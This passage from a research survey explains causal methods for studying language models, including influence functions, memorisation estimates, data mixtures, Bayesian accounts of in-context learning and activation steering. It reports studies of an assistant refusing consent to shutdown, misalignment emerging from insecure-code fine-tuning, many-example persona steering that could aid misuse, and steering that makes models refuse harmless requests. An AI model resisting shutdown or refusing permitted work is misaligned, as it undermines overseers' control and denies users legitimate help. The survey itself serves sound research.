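Let Y(D) be a measure of behaviour, such as the rate of flattery, in a model trained on the dataset D. The effect of a set of texts S is

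Y(D) − Y(D without S).

Researchers can also study smaller changes by giving each text i a weight βᵢ. The weight is 1 in the original training, 0 if the developer leaves the text out and 2 if the text counts twice.

The estimand must also specify what, if anything, replaces the removed texts. If nothing replaces them, the second model gets less training. If other texts do, the difference between the models includes the effect of the replacements. The researcher also has to choose between the effect on one particular model and the average effect over many training runs, because the same texts in a different random order produce a different model. Finally, a filter seldom removes only the property it targets. Frauen and colleagues note that filtering out toxic text may remove a disproportionate amount of text in dialect, so the filter's effect may include the effect of losing that dialect text.

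Retraining a large model without S can take as much computation as the original training, and a developer with a thousand suspect sources would need a thousand such runs. Random differences between runs can also hide the effect of a small set of texts, so each comparison may need several runs. Retraining takes a lot of computation even in research on a narrow question. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, a 2026 paper on how models learn grammar, reports that checking its results by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on a single GPU.

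### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of a training text using only the trained model. Training adjusts the model's weights to minimise the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training texts. The loss on a text is minus the log of the probability the model gives it.

Suppose a model has a single weight w, and its loss on text i is ½(w − xᵢ)². If nine texts have x = 0 and one has x = 20, training sets w to the average, 2. There, the loss on the unusual text has a slope of 2 − 20 = −18, so this text pulls w upwards. The total loss has a curvature of 10 (1 from each text), and the higher the curvature, the less a single text can move w. Dividing the slope by the curvature gives −1.8, so the influence function predicts that w would fall from 2 to 0.2 without the unusual text. Retraining on the other nine texts gives 0. The prediction is slightly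 off because removing a text also lowers the curvature, from 10 to 9.

In a model with many weights, the influence of text i on a quantity φ, such as the loss on a particular answer, is

−∇φ(w*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w*).

Here w* stands for the trained weights, ∇ℓᵢ for the slope of the text's loss in every direction, and ∇φ for the slope of φ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures of the total loss, and multiplying by its inverse corresponds to dividing by 10 in the example. A text has more influence if it moves the weights in a direction where the loss on the other texts rises slowly. The formula gives the effect of slightly increasing the text's weight in the total loss, so leaving the text out has roughly the opposite effect.

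The Hessian of a model with a billion weights has a billion rows and a billion columns, which is too many numbers to store. It also has no inverse, because some changes to the weights leave the loss the same, so the curvature in those directions is zero. Researchers usually add a small constant to every curvature (damping) so that the Hessian can be inverted, and use an approximation that takes less memory.

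In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous maximum was 300 million. The researchers approximated the Hessian with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the Hessian from much smaller matrices.

One query was an answer in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts shared short strings of words with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government with no right "to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top texts included a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal wants the crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert. Influence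 was spread over many texts, which suggests that typical behaviour does not come from memorising a handful of them. Influence fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

Grosse and colleagues warned that influence functions approximate real retraining poorly. They capture a more local change around the trained weights, and probably miss cases where a text helps form a new circuit. The shutdown result therefore shows which texts make such an answer more likely, but not whether a model trained without them would have consented.

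### A Bayesian version

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the matrix by considering many possible settings of the weights instead of one. Each setting w gets a posterior probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ ℓᵢ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The first term is the likelihood of the training data, because the loss is minus a log probability. The second is a prior centred on the trained weights, and a larger γ keeps the settings closer to them. The influence of text i on φ is then

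−Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w)).

The covariance is positive if the two quantities tend to rise and fall together. Giving a text slightly more weight makes the settings that predict it well more probable. If those settings also predict a certain answer well, the expected loss on that answer falls.

In the one-weight example with γ = 0, the posterior for w has mean 2 and variance 1/10, the inverse of the curvature. The covariance between the unusual text's loss and w is −18 × 1/10 = −1.8. The text's influence on w is the negative of this covariance, 1.8, as before. In a large model, the sampled weights also vary most in the directions with the least curvature, so there is no need to calculate the inverse.

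Kreer and colleagues draw the samples by starting from the trained weights and taking ordinary training steps, with added random noise and a pull back towards those weights. After each step, they record the losses on the training texts and the queries. On the largest language models they timed, with 18 queries and 400 training texts, their method was about 100 times as fast as EK-FAC. On a small image classifier, EK-FAC was about five times as fast as their method.

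They also compared the estimates with real retraining. For the language-model test, they fine-tuned a 14-million-parameter model 100 times, each time on a random half of 4,096 Wikipedia passages. They predicted the losses after each run by adding up the estimated influences of the passages in that half. A perfect method's predictions would have a rank correlation of 1 with the actual losses.

| Method | Rank correlation |
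|---|---|
| Slopes alone, without the Hessian | 0.198 |
| EK-FAC | 0.221 |
| Bayesian version | 0.110 |

All three correlations are low, and including the curvature barely helped. The Bayesian version scored half as well as EK-FAC, even after a wide search for good settings, although it had matched EK-FAC on images. Kreer and colleagues blame the difficulty of sampling language models' weights and expect better samplers to close the gap. But γ and the other settings help define the posterior, so changing them also changes the quantity being estimated. The approach also assumes that retraining behaves somewhat like sampling from this posterior. In the image experiments, every method's scores varied considerably with the random seed. The team concludes that either this test is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

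Adding up the influences of individual texts also fails when the texts interact. As with backup attention heads, two texts that state the same fact can each have an influence near zero, even though leaving out both would keep the model from learning it.

Simple text search is a serious rival to these methods. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that standard keyword search beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks but loses on others. Those benchmarks test whether a method finds texts known to support a fact, which is easier than showing that the model would not have learned the fact without them. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that one family of methods may give an incomplete picture, and that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim.

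### Comparing texts before and after training

Researchers who can't retrain a model can sometimes use a natural experiment, in which something outside their control assigned the treatment almost at random. Developers usually shuffle the pretraining texts and run through them about once, and some publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Because of the shuffle, chance largely determines which texts the model has trained on by each checkpoint.

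Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, use this to estimate memorisation, which they define as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics. Here is an example with invented log probabilities:

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
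| Texts used for training in between | −5,200 | −5,150 | +50 |
| Texts never used for training | −5,100 | −5,070 | +30 |

The model improved on both groups because it was getting better at language in general. It improved by 20 more on the first group, and this difference is the estimate of memorisation. Comparing only the later scores would suggest that training on the first group's texts had made them harder to predict, because those texts were harder to begin with.

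The method's main assumption is that without training on the first group, both groups would have improved by the same amount. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Economists usually test the first assumption by checking whether the groups' outcomes changed by similar amounts before the treatment. Lesci and colleagues rely mainly on the random order of the texts, which makes the assumption plausible even if the groups differ somewhat in difficulty.

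Using one GPU, they measured memorisation of 16,300 sequences at 96 checkpoints of the Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and for longer, and the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. By the end of the first pass through the data, many groups of texts no longer had a detectable effect, and the most recently seen groups had the largest effects. Each group contained only about 100 sampled sequences, so some small effects may have gone undetected. They suggest that developers who want a model to learn from certain texts without memorising them should use those texts early in training.

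This method works because memorisation can be measured separately for each text. A model has only one rate of flattery at each checkpoint, and there is no untreated copy of the model for comparison, so the same calculation cannot identify which texts made it flatter people.

### A cut-off in the vocabulary

Before training, a tokeniser divides each text into tokens. Common tokenisers build their vocabulary by adding one token at a time, for example by merging the most frequent pair of existing tokens, until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose. The model receives "hello" as one token if it is among the first 32,000 additions, but might receive "he" and "llo" if it just misses the cut-off.

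In *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025) estimate how much including a string in the vocabulary changes the probability a model gives it. Strings inside the vocabulary are more common than those outside it, so comparing the two groups as a whole would be misleading. The team therefore compares strings just before and just after the cut-off, a method known as regression discontinuity. They fit a line to the strings' log probabilities by rank, allow it to jump at the cut-off, and take the jump as the effect.

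The assumption is that without the cut-off, average log probability would change smoothly with rank. If something else also changed abruptly at that rank, the jump would include its effect. As a check, the team varied the number of strings in the comparison. The estimate was unstable with fewer than 500 strings but stable with at least 1,000 on each side, and fitting curves instead of a line gave similar results.

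In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log probability at the cut-off was −7.72 for strings with their own token and −10.60 for those without. This difference of 2.88 means that having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of about 2.7. A perfect model would show no difference, since the characters are the same either way. The effect dropped early in training but then grew as training continued. These estimates apply to strings near the cut-off, and the effect of splitting a very common word could be different.

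### Choosing a mixture of training data

Developers often need to make decisions about whole kinds of data, such as whether to include more code or more maths. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for judging attribution methods by how useful they are for pretraining decisions. In *CausalMix*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use many small training runs to make a similar decision for fine-tuning.

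They fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters 512 times, each time on 100,000 examples of coding, instruction following, maths, knowledge and safety. For each run, they drew a pool of candidate examples, measured its difficulty, complexity and writing quality, and chose the proportions of the five kinds at random. The proportions are the treatment, and the average score on a set of tests is the outcome. Their statistical model is

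score ≈ g(x) + Σₖ θₖ(x) log Tₖ,

where x describes the pool, g(x) is the baseline score for such a pool, Tₖ is the share of kind k, and θₖ is the benefit of increasing that share. They estimate θ with double machine learning, the method used earlier on a router's logs. Because they chose the proportions at random, there is no confounding to remove. The adjustment for the pool can still reduce noise and let the best mixture depend on the data available.

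One version of CausalMix gives each kind of data a share proportional to its θ, which maximises the formula when every θ is positive. If the estimates are 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1, the shares are 50%, 33%, 17%, 0% and 0%. Dropping a kind entirely is risky because θ describes small changes within the range of mixtures tested in the runs. The other version predicts the scores of 100,000 random mixtures and averages the best 100.

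The table compares the second version with equal shares on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800,000 examples.

| Tests | Equal shares | CausalMix |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 60.9 | 59.4 |
| Reasoning | 64.6 | 62.9 |
| Maths | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Coding | 53.6 | 64.4 |
| Instruction following | 68.6 | 67.5 |
| Safety | 53.5 | 61.0 |
| Average of the above | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Average on tests not used to choose the mixture | 49.6 | 48.0 |

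The gain of 2.3 points comes entirely from coding and safety, and the other four scores fell slightly. The safety test in this set measures whether answers are truthful, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles harmful requests. CausalMix and every other method in the comparison did worse than equal shares on the tests that were not used to choose the mixture. The method seems to have found mixtures that suit particular tests.

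On the 0.5-billion-parameter model, the first version beat equal shares by 2.9 points with both 100,000 and 400,000 examples, but it beat the best rival method by only 0.2 and 0.8 points respectively. An ordinary regression that ignored the pool's properties scored 61.3 on the larger model, achieving more than half of the gain over equal shares. Tang and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so differences of a point or less could easily be due to chance.

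They also applied the results of the 512 runs to a new dataset of long solutions to maths and coding problems, and to a 4-billion-parameter model from a newer family. CausalMix scored 66.7, compared with 63.8 for equal shares and 64.7 for the best mixture from the original runs. This is better evidence that the estimates carry over, though it again rests on one run per mixture.

Using small runs to choose data for a large model works only if the best mixtures are much the same at both sizes. With 800,000 examples, the first version of CausalMix did better on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and the second did better at 7 billion, so the ranking can change. Other effects of training vary with size too. Lesci and colleagues could predict memorisation in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model from the 410-million-parameter one, but predictions from the two smallest models were less reliable, perhaps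 because their training was unstable. The effect of tokenisation was about a third as large at 850 million parameters as at 57 million.

CausalMix also cannot represent interactions between kinds of data, such as maths examples that help only when the mixture includes code, because its formula adds up a separate contribution from each kind.

### Effects hidden by later training

Most of these methods examine one stage of training. Grosse and colleagues took some of their queries from a fine-tuned assistant but calculated the influences in pretrained models, so their results can't show whether the refusal to be shut down came from stories about Hal or from the fine-tuning examples.

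Later training can also hide an effect of the pretraining data without removing it. Suppose that leaving certain chemistry texts out of pretraining would lower a model's rate of dangerous answers from 60% to 5%. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to decline 99% of dangerous requests, with or without those texts. The finished models give dangerous answers 0.6% and 0.05% of the time, so the effect shrinks from 55 percentage points to about half a point. A jailbreak that gets past the refusals would restore the full difference. A developer who tested the finished models only without jailbreaks would conclude that the chemistry texts hardly mattered.

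## Predicting behaviour by treating the prompt as evidence

If a prompt lists a few English words, each with its French translation, a language model will usually translate the next word, even without an instruction. One explanation for such in-context learning treats the examples as evidence about what kind of text the model is completing. If this explanation is right, Bayes' rule should predict how many examples it takes to change the model's answer.

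### Inferring a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed this explanation in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, and the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits them as the first to do so. In their account, the parts of a document usually belong together, so a model that can work out from the first few lines what kind of document it is completing will predict the rest better. Xie and colleagues use the term "concept" for the hidden property that the parts have in common. A list of translated words resembles a document whose concept is "English words and their French translations", so the model continues it with another translation.

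As a formula, the probability of an answer y after a prompt x is an average over concepts c:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x), where P(c | x) is proportional to P(x | c) P(c).

The prior, P(c), comes from pretraining, and the likelihood, P(x | c), measures how well the concept predicts the prompt.

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews whose labels are either ordinary or reversed (praise is labelled negative). Reversed labels have a prior probability of 1%, and in either case 10% of the labels are mistakes. Each reversed example multiplies the odds of reversed labels by 9 (90% divided by 10%), which adds 2.2 to the log odds.

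| Reversed examples in the prompt | Probability that the labels are reversed | Probability that the next label is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

The evidence grows by the same amount each time, but the answer changes slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The hypothesis predicts an S-shaped curve like this.

Xie and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial dataset. After training on it, both transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, could learn from examples in a prompt. The structure of the data can therefore be enough to produce in-context learning. This result doesn't establish that large models trained on web text learn in the same way.

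### A formula for examples and steering

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the hypothesis into a formula that also covers steering vectors. They consider a target concept, such as a narcissistic persona, and a single alternative, which is everything else. The prompt contains N examples of answers that fit the persona. The steering has strength m, with negative values steering away from the persona. The formula is

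log posterior odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α),

where the odds compare the persona with the alternative. The probability of an answer that fits the persona is 1/(1 + e^(−log posterior odds)).

The term b is the log prior odds, before any examples or steering. It is negative for a persona that the model rarely adopts.

The term γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the examples. Every example fits the persona and contradicts the alternative, so if the examples were independent evidence, each would add the same amount, as in the film reviews. But earlier work on long prompts had found that each further example has less effect, following a power law. Bigelow and colleagues therefore assume, in effect, that the nth example adds A/n^α. N examples then add about A·N^(1−α)/(1−α), and γ stands for A/(1−α). With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds about 0.05. This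 discount is based on observations of models, not on Bayes' rule, which gives α = 0 for independent examples.

The term a·m is the effect of steering. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the model represents the persona along one direction in its activations, roughly perpendicular to the directions for other concepts, and that the log odds rise linearly along it. Adding m times this direction to the activations then raises the log odds by a·m, where a is a constant, whatever the prompt contains. They describe this as changing the prior, though the name is partly a convention, because a fixed extra piece of evidence would have the same effect. Experiments can test whether the effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up, so that the same steering shifts the log odds as much after 100 examples as after none.

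The tipping point N* is the number of examples at which the persona and the alternative are equally probable. Setting the log odds to zero and solving for N gives

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

With invented values of b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and a = 2, the tipping point is 6² = 36 examples without steering. It falls to 4² = 16 at m = 1 and rises to 8² = 64 at m = −1. The table gives the probability of an answer that fits the persona.

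| Examples | Steered away (m = −1) | Not steered (m = 0) | Steered towards (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 16 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

Steering towards the persona raises the probability by less than 2 percentage points with no examples, but by 38 points with 16. A developer who tested a steering vector only on short prompts could wrongly conclude that it has very little effect.

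Steering away from the persona delays the change but can't prevent it, because the steering term is fixed while the evidence keeps growing. At m = −3, the tipping point is 144 examples. Moving it to 10,000 would take m = −47, and real models stop responding predictably to steering long before that. The same arithmetic could help someone misuse a model, but developers can also use it to work out how long the prompts in their safety tests need to be.

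### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Each set matches a persona that models seldom adopt: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist, and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the other half, so a vector that merely made the model say "yes" more often would not appear to succeed.

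The main tests used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B) and up to 128 examples. For each combination of 25 example counts and 29 steering strengths, the team averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts. They fitted a, b, γ and α to these 725 averages, separately for each model and persona.

To check the predictions, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the missing averages from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged across the five personas, was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the tipping points. Gemma's tipping points were equally predictable, and Qwen's somewhat less so (0.91).

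The formula also worked on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (0.98), which adopted the personas after only a few examples, and on a task with altered sentiment labels (0.96). It was less accurate for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science (0.87).

These predictions cover new steering strengths for a model and persona that the team had already measured. Predicting the tipping point of a new persona would require its four parameters, and the tests don't show how to obtain them without first measuring that persona. The correlations are also weaker evidence than they look, because many of the averages lie close to 100%, and other S-shaped formulas would predict those correctly too. A correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, so it would still be 1 if every predicted tipping point were twice the real one.

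Because the formula describes averages, it can't show which side of the tipping point a particular conversation is on. An average of 50% could mean that every prompt produces the persona's answer half the time, or that half of the prompts almost always produce it and the others almost never do. The formula also simplifies by allowing only two concepts, since examples of narcissistic answers might make a model more psychopathic as well.

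When steering was too strong, the answers fell back towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. Steering had no clear effect in one other model, phi-4-mini-instruct. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that this model may not represent the concepts along straight directions, or that their method for building the vectors may have failed.

### Whether models follow Bayes' rule

Fitting a formula with four adjustable parameters is a lenient test of whether language models update as Bayes' rule requires. Coin flips and similar problems allow a stricter test because the Bayesian answer is known.

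Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, showed models 100 flips of a coin that changed from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through. They then fitted a discount factor to each model's predictions. With a factor of 0.9, the earlier counts of heads and tails shrink by a tenth before each new flip, so a flip from ten flips ago counts about a third as much as the latest one. A factor of 1 gives Bayes' rule for a coin that never changes. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, fitted such factors to predictions about a loaded die and a series of random numbers, both of which also changed halfway through.

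*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. Suppose a model has seen 50 coin flips and gives the next one a 60% chance of heads. It then generates the next 100 flips itself, and the researchers repeat this many times from the same 50 flips. The generated flips contain no new information about the coin, so a Bayesian's average prediction at the end would still be 60%. If the average drifts to 70%, the model has changed its prediction based on its own guesses. Statisticians call a series of predictions with no such drift a martingale.

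*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested models on coins whose bias stayed the same and on film ratings. In the film task, a model sees 50 ratings by one user, works out which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts another rating. The team scored the distance between the model's probabilities and the Bayesian ones from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap).

| Study | What Bayes' rule requires | What the models did |
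|---|---|---|
| Falck and colleagues | No drift | After 50 coin flips, most models passed over the next 25 flips, but failures were more frequent over the next 100. With numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test |
| Gupta and colleagues | A discount factor of 1, if the coin never changes | Factors from 0.31 to 0.91 |
| Zhang and colleagues | A discount factor of 1, if nothing changes | Factors below 1 for every model on both tasks |
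| Samanta and colleagues | A distance of 0 | From the smallest Llama model (3 billion parameters) to the largest (70 billion), the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the user's type but rose from 28 to 53 for the next rating |

The fitted discount factors imply that the models' predictions depend mostly on very recent flips. Llama-3.1-8B has a factor of 0.88, so the weights of all past flips add up to the equivalent of at most about eight flips at full weight. For the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, with a factor of 0.31, the total is less than two. Both teams report that instruction tuning generally makes models discount past flips faster, though in Gupta and colleagues' figures Mistral-7B's factor rose from 0.69 to 0.91 after tuning.

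Forgetting does not by itself contradict Bayes' rule. The coin and the die did change, and a Bayesian who thought they might change would also give more weight to recent evidence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models update soundly but discount old evidence, because the gap between a model and its best-fitting filter was typically under 13% of the total error. But the rest of the total is the gap between the filter and the truth, so that percentage would be small whenever the filter predicted badly.

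Forgetting also cannot explain the drift. A model with discounted counts of 6 heads and 4 tails gives heads a probability of 60%. With a discount factor of 0.9, another head would raise the prediction to 64%, and a tail would lower it to 54%. Weighting these by their probabilities gives 0.6 × 64% + 0.4 × 54% = 60%, so a model that only forgot would pass Falck and colleagues' test. The models that failed must depart from Bayes' rule in some other way. The failures over short runs are the strongest evidence of this, because small errors accumulate over long runs. A 1% chance of going wrong at each step becomes a 63% chance of going wrong at least once in 100 steps.

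With the fixed coins, the models made errors in how much they updated. Smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Smaller models could also give visibly different predictions when the same flips arrived one message at a time instead of all in one prompt. These predictions should have matched, because the format gives no evidence about the coin.

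In the film task, the larger models were better at inferring the concept, the first half of Xie and colleagues' formula, but their predictions were further from the Bayesian ones. Part of that distance is unavoidable because the models saw only each type's average rating for a film, while the Bayesian calculation used the full spread of ratings. A model that puts nearly all its probability on four stars will score badly if real ratings range from three to five, even if four is the best single guess.

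Some of the errors come from the models' priors. All the models that Gupta and colleagues tested favoured heads before seeing any flips. Models without instruction tuning gave heads a probability of about 60% to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated, but as few as three example flips clearly improved the estimates.

Together, the four studies support the claim that examples usually move a model's predictions in the direction Bayes' rule requires, but often by the wrong amount. The models in these tests, and those to which Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula, date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current models.

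### Predicting an answer without explaining it

Predictions that follow Bayes' rule don't show that a model carries out the rule internally, and Gupta and colleagues say they do not claim that it does.

The S-shaped response to steering is weak evidence of an internal belief. The log odds of "yes" against "no" equal the logit difference between the two answers, so anything that changes this difference by a constant will look like a change in the prior, even if the model infers nothing about personas. The finding that the effects of steering and examples are additive is more informative, because the effect of steering could easily have grown or shrunk with the number of examples.

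An experiment on the model's internals could test the stronger claim. A researcher would look for an activation that tracks the log odds and swap it between prompts, as in an interchange intervention. With the invented numbers above, moving this activation from a prompt with 36 examples into one with none should raise the probability of the persona's answer from 0.2% to 50%. Steering at m = 1 should then raise that probability to 88%. If the swap had a smaller effect, the examples would also be influencing the answer in some other way.

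The studies' findings about mechanisms are inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much attention a model gave to part of a sequence and the quality of its estimate. Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.85 between attention to past evidence and the error in Llama-3.1-8B's updates on the die task, but elsewhere in the paper they describe attention and the quality of the updates as unrelated.

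A developer who only wants to predict when a behaviour will appear can use Bigelow and colleagues' formula without knowing the mechanism, provided that the prompts and steering strengths resemble those already measured. Knowing the mechanism matters more outside that range, where the formula has failed for strong steering.

### Training data as evidence about a character

Fine-tuning examples can also serve as evidence. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that prompt. In its strictest form, the idea is that fine-tuning works roughly like Bayes' rule:

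P(character | examples) is proportional to P(examples | character) P(character).

This could explain a result that surprised many researchers. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then also expressed wishes to harm people. Here is how a single example of insecure code, which the user did not ask for, would change the probabilities of three characters, using invented numbers:

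| Character | Before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 98% | 0.1% | 15% |
| Careless | 1.5% | 20% | 46% |
| Malicious | 0.5% | 50% | 39% |

The example is only about code, but a malicious character would also behave badly elsewhere. Now suppose the user explicitly asked for insecure code and all three characters would comply 90% of the time. The likelihoods are then equal, so the probabilities don't change. In real experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts prevented the broader misbehaviour. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

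Marks and colleagues also cite studies that intervened on the supposed causes. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training of this kind. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. Strengthening the feature made misbehaviour more common, and weakening it made misbehaviour less common. Tice and colleagues (2026) changed something closer to the prior by adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly to the pretraining data, which made the finished assistant behave worse. Adding descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better.

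One of Marks and colleagues' own experiments counts against the strict version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and a harmful task. The model continued the message with "heads", which led to the probability problem, 88% of the time and with "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the pretrained version of the model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. If fine-tuning had only changed which character the Assistant is, it should not have affected predictions about a coin flip in the user's message. Marks and colleagues conclude that the strict version is probably too strong, though they still find the broader account useful.

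Fine-tuning also differs from Bayes' rule in how it treats repetition. If a developer trains on the same 1,000 examples three times, the second and third passes add no evidence, so the posterior should not change after the first pass. But the weights keep changing, by an amount that depends on settings the developer chooses.

The broader account is hard to refute because it doesn't specify the characters or their probabilities in advance. For example, some apparently nonsensical strings make models comply with harmful requests, although no plausible character would find the strings persuasive. Marks and colleagues attribute this to faults in how the model simulates the Assistant. They may be right, but if researchers can set aside awkward results as faults, they need to make their predictions beforehand.

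One way to do that would be to measure the quantities in the formula. A researcher could describe several characters, one at a time, in a pretrained model's prompt and record the probability the model gives to the fine-tuning answers. The researcher could then use Bayes' rule to predict from these likelihoods which character's traits fine-tuning will strengthen. The most useful test would compare two datasets that teach the same narrow habit but point to different characters. If the two fine-tuned models behaved alike on unrelated questions, the account would have failed.

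## Choosing where and how strongly to steer a model's activations

To steer a model, a developer has to choose a vector to add to its activations, the place to add it and the strength.

The usual vector is a difference of means. The developer runs the model on texts that show a trait and on texts that don't, and subtracts one set's average activations from the other's. Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on requests the model refuses and (1, 2) on requests it answers. The steering vector v is then (2, −1). When the model processes a new prompt, software replaces that layer's activations h with

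h + αv,

where α is the strength. With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 1) become (2, 0.5).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common, such as their language, but keeps every difference between them, so the sets should differ in the trait and as little else as possible. After choosing a site and a strength, the developer measures the effect and side effects on prompts that weren't used to make any of the choices.

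### Scoring attention heads by their effect on long answers

A researcher can sometimes find a good site by looking at a single token, such as the "Sorry" that opens a refusal. Writing in verse has no such token. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, score each attention head by its effect on whole answers instead. Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) has four steps:

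1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one place, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse" before the same question.
2. Record the model's answer to each prompt, about 128 tokens long.
3. Run the model on the prose prompt, but give one head its activation from the verse prompt. The head's score is log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer).
4. Repeat this for every head and every pair, and steer the heads with the highest average scores.

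The score equals the head's indirect effect plus a constant that is the same for every head, so it ranks the heads in the same order as their indirect effects. The log probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up. A head that raises the log probability of each of 128 tokens by 0.05 raises the total by 6.4. A gradient-based approximation worked as well as exact patching.

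The team tried to make models do three things: refuse harmless requests, criticise a haiku that the user loves, and answer in verse. They compared GCM with choosing heads at random and with choosing the heads that best let a probe predict the behaviour. For each method, they tried 12 percentages of the heads, from 1% to 100%, and ten steering strengths. An answer counted as a success only if a judge model gave it full marks for the behaviour, relevance and fluency.

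The table gives success rates for difference-of-means vectors, averaged over all 120 settings. The three percentages in each cell are for heads chosen by GCM, by probes and at random.

| Aim | Qwen1.5-14B | OLMo-2-13B | SOLAR-10.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 46 / 20 / 25 | 55 / 58 / 28 | 24 / 14 / 13 |
| Less sycophancy | 78 / 66 / 64 | 70 / 64 / 53 | 79 / 71 / 60 |
| Verse | 28 / 17 / 17 | 34 / 12 / 11 | 46 / 15 / 13 |

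GCM beat the probes in eight of the nine cases. With two other ways of steering included, GCM averaged 40%, probes 34% and random heads 27%. The reported p-values are tiny, but their calculation assumes that 3,240 settings are independent, when these come from only nine combinations of model and aim.

With well-chosen settings, steering at most 5% of the heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal in SOLAR. But the team used the same 50 pairs to choose the heads, build the vectors, tune the settings and measure success. On new datasets, success rates were 40% to 80% for refusal, 20% to 80% for verse and 10% to 30% for sycophancy.

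Selecting heads carefully was also not always necessary. Steering a random 3% of the heads was enough for 100% success on the original sycophancy prompts. For some models and aims, steering every head at low strength worked as well as steering the selected ones, though it sometimes made answers less fluent or relevant. Steering every head at low strength also barely lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while steering the smallest sets of heads tended to lower them most.

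### Why locating a fact may not help to edit it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact as Meng and colleagues did, by causal tracing, which adds noise to the prompt and then restores activations. Then they edited the weights of one layer to make the model give a false answer, for example that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden.

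Tracing did not predict where the edits would work. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

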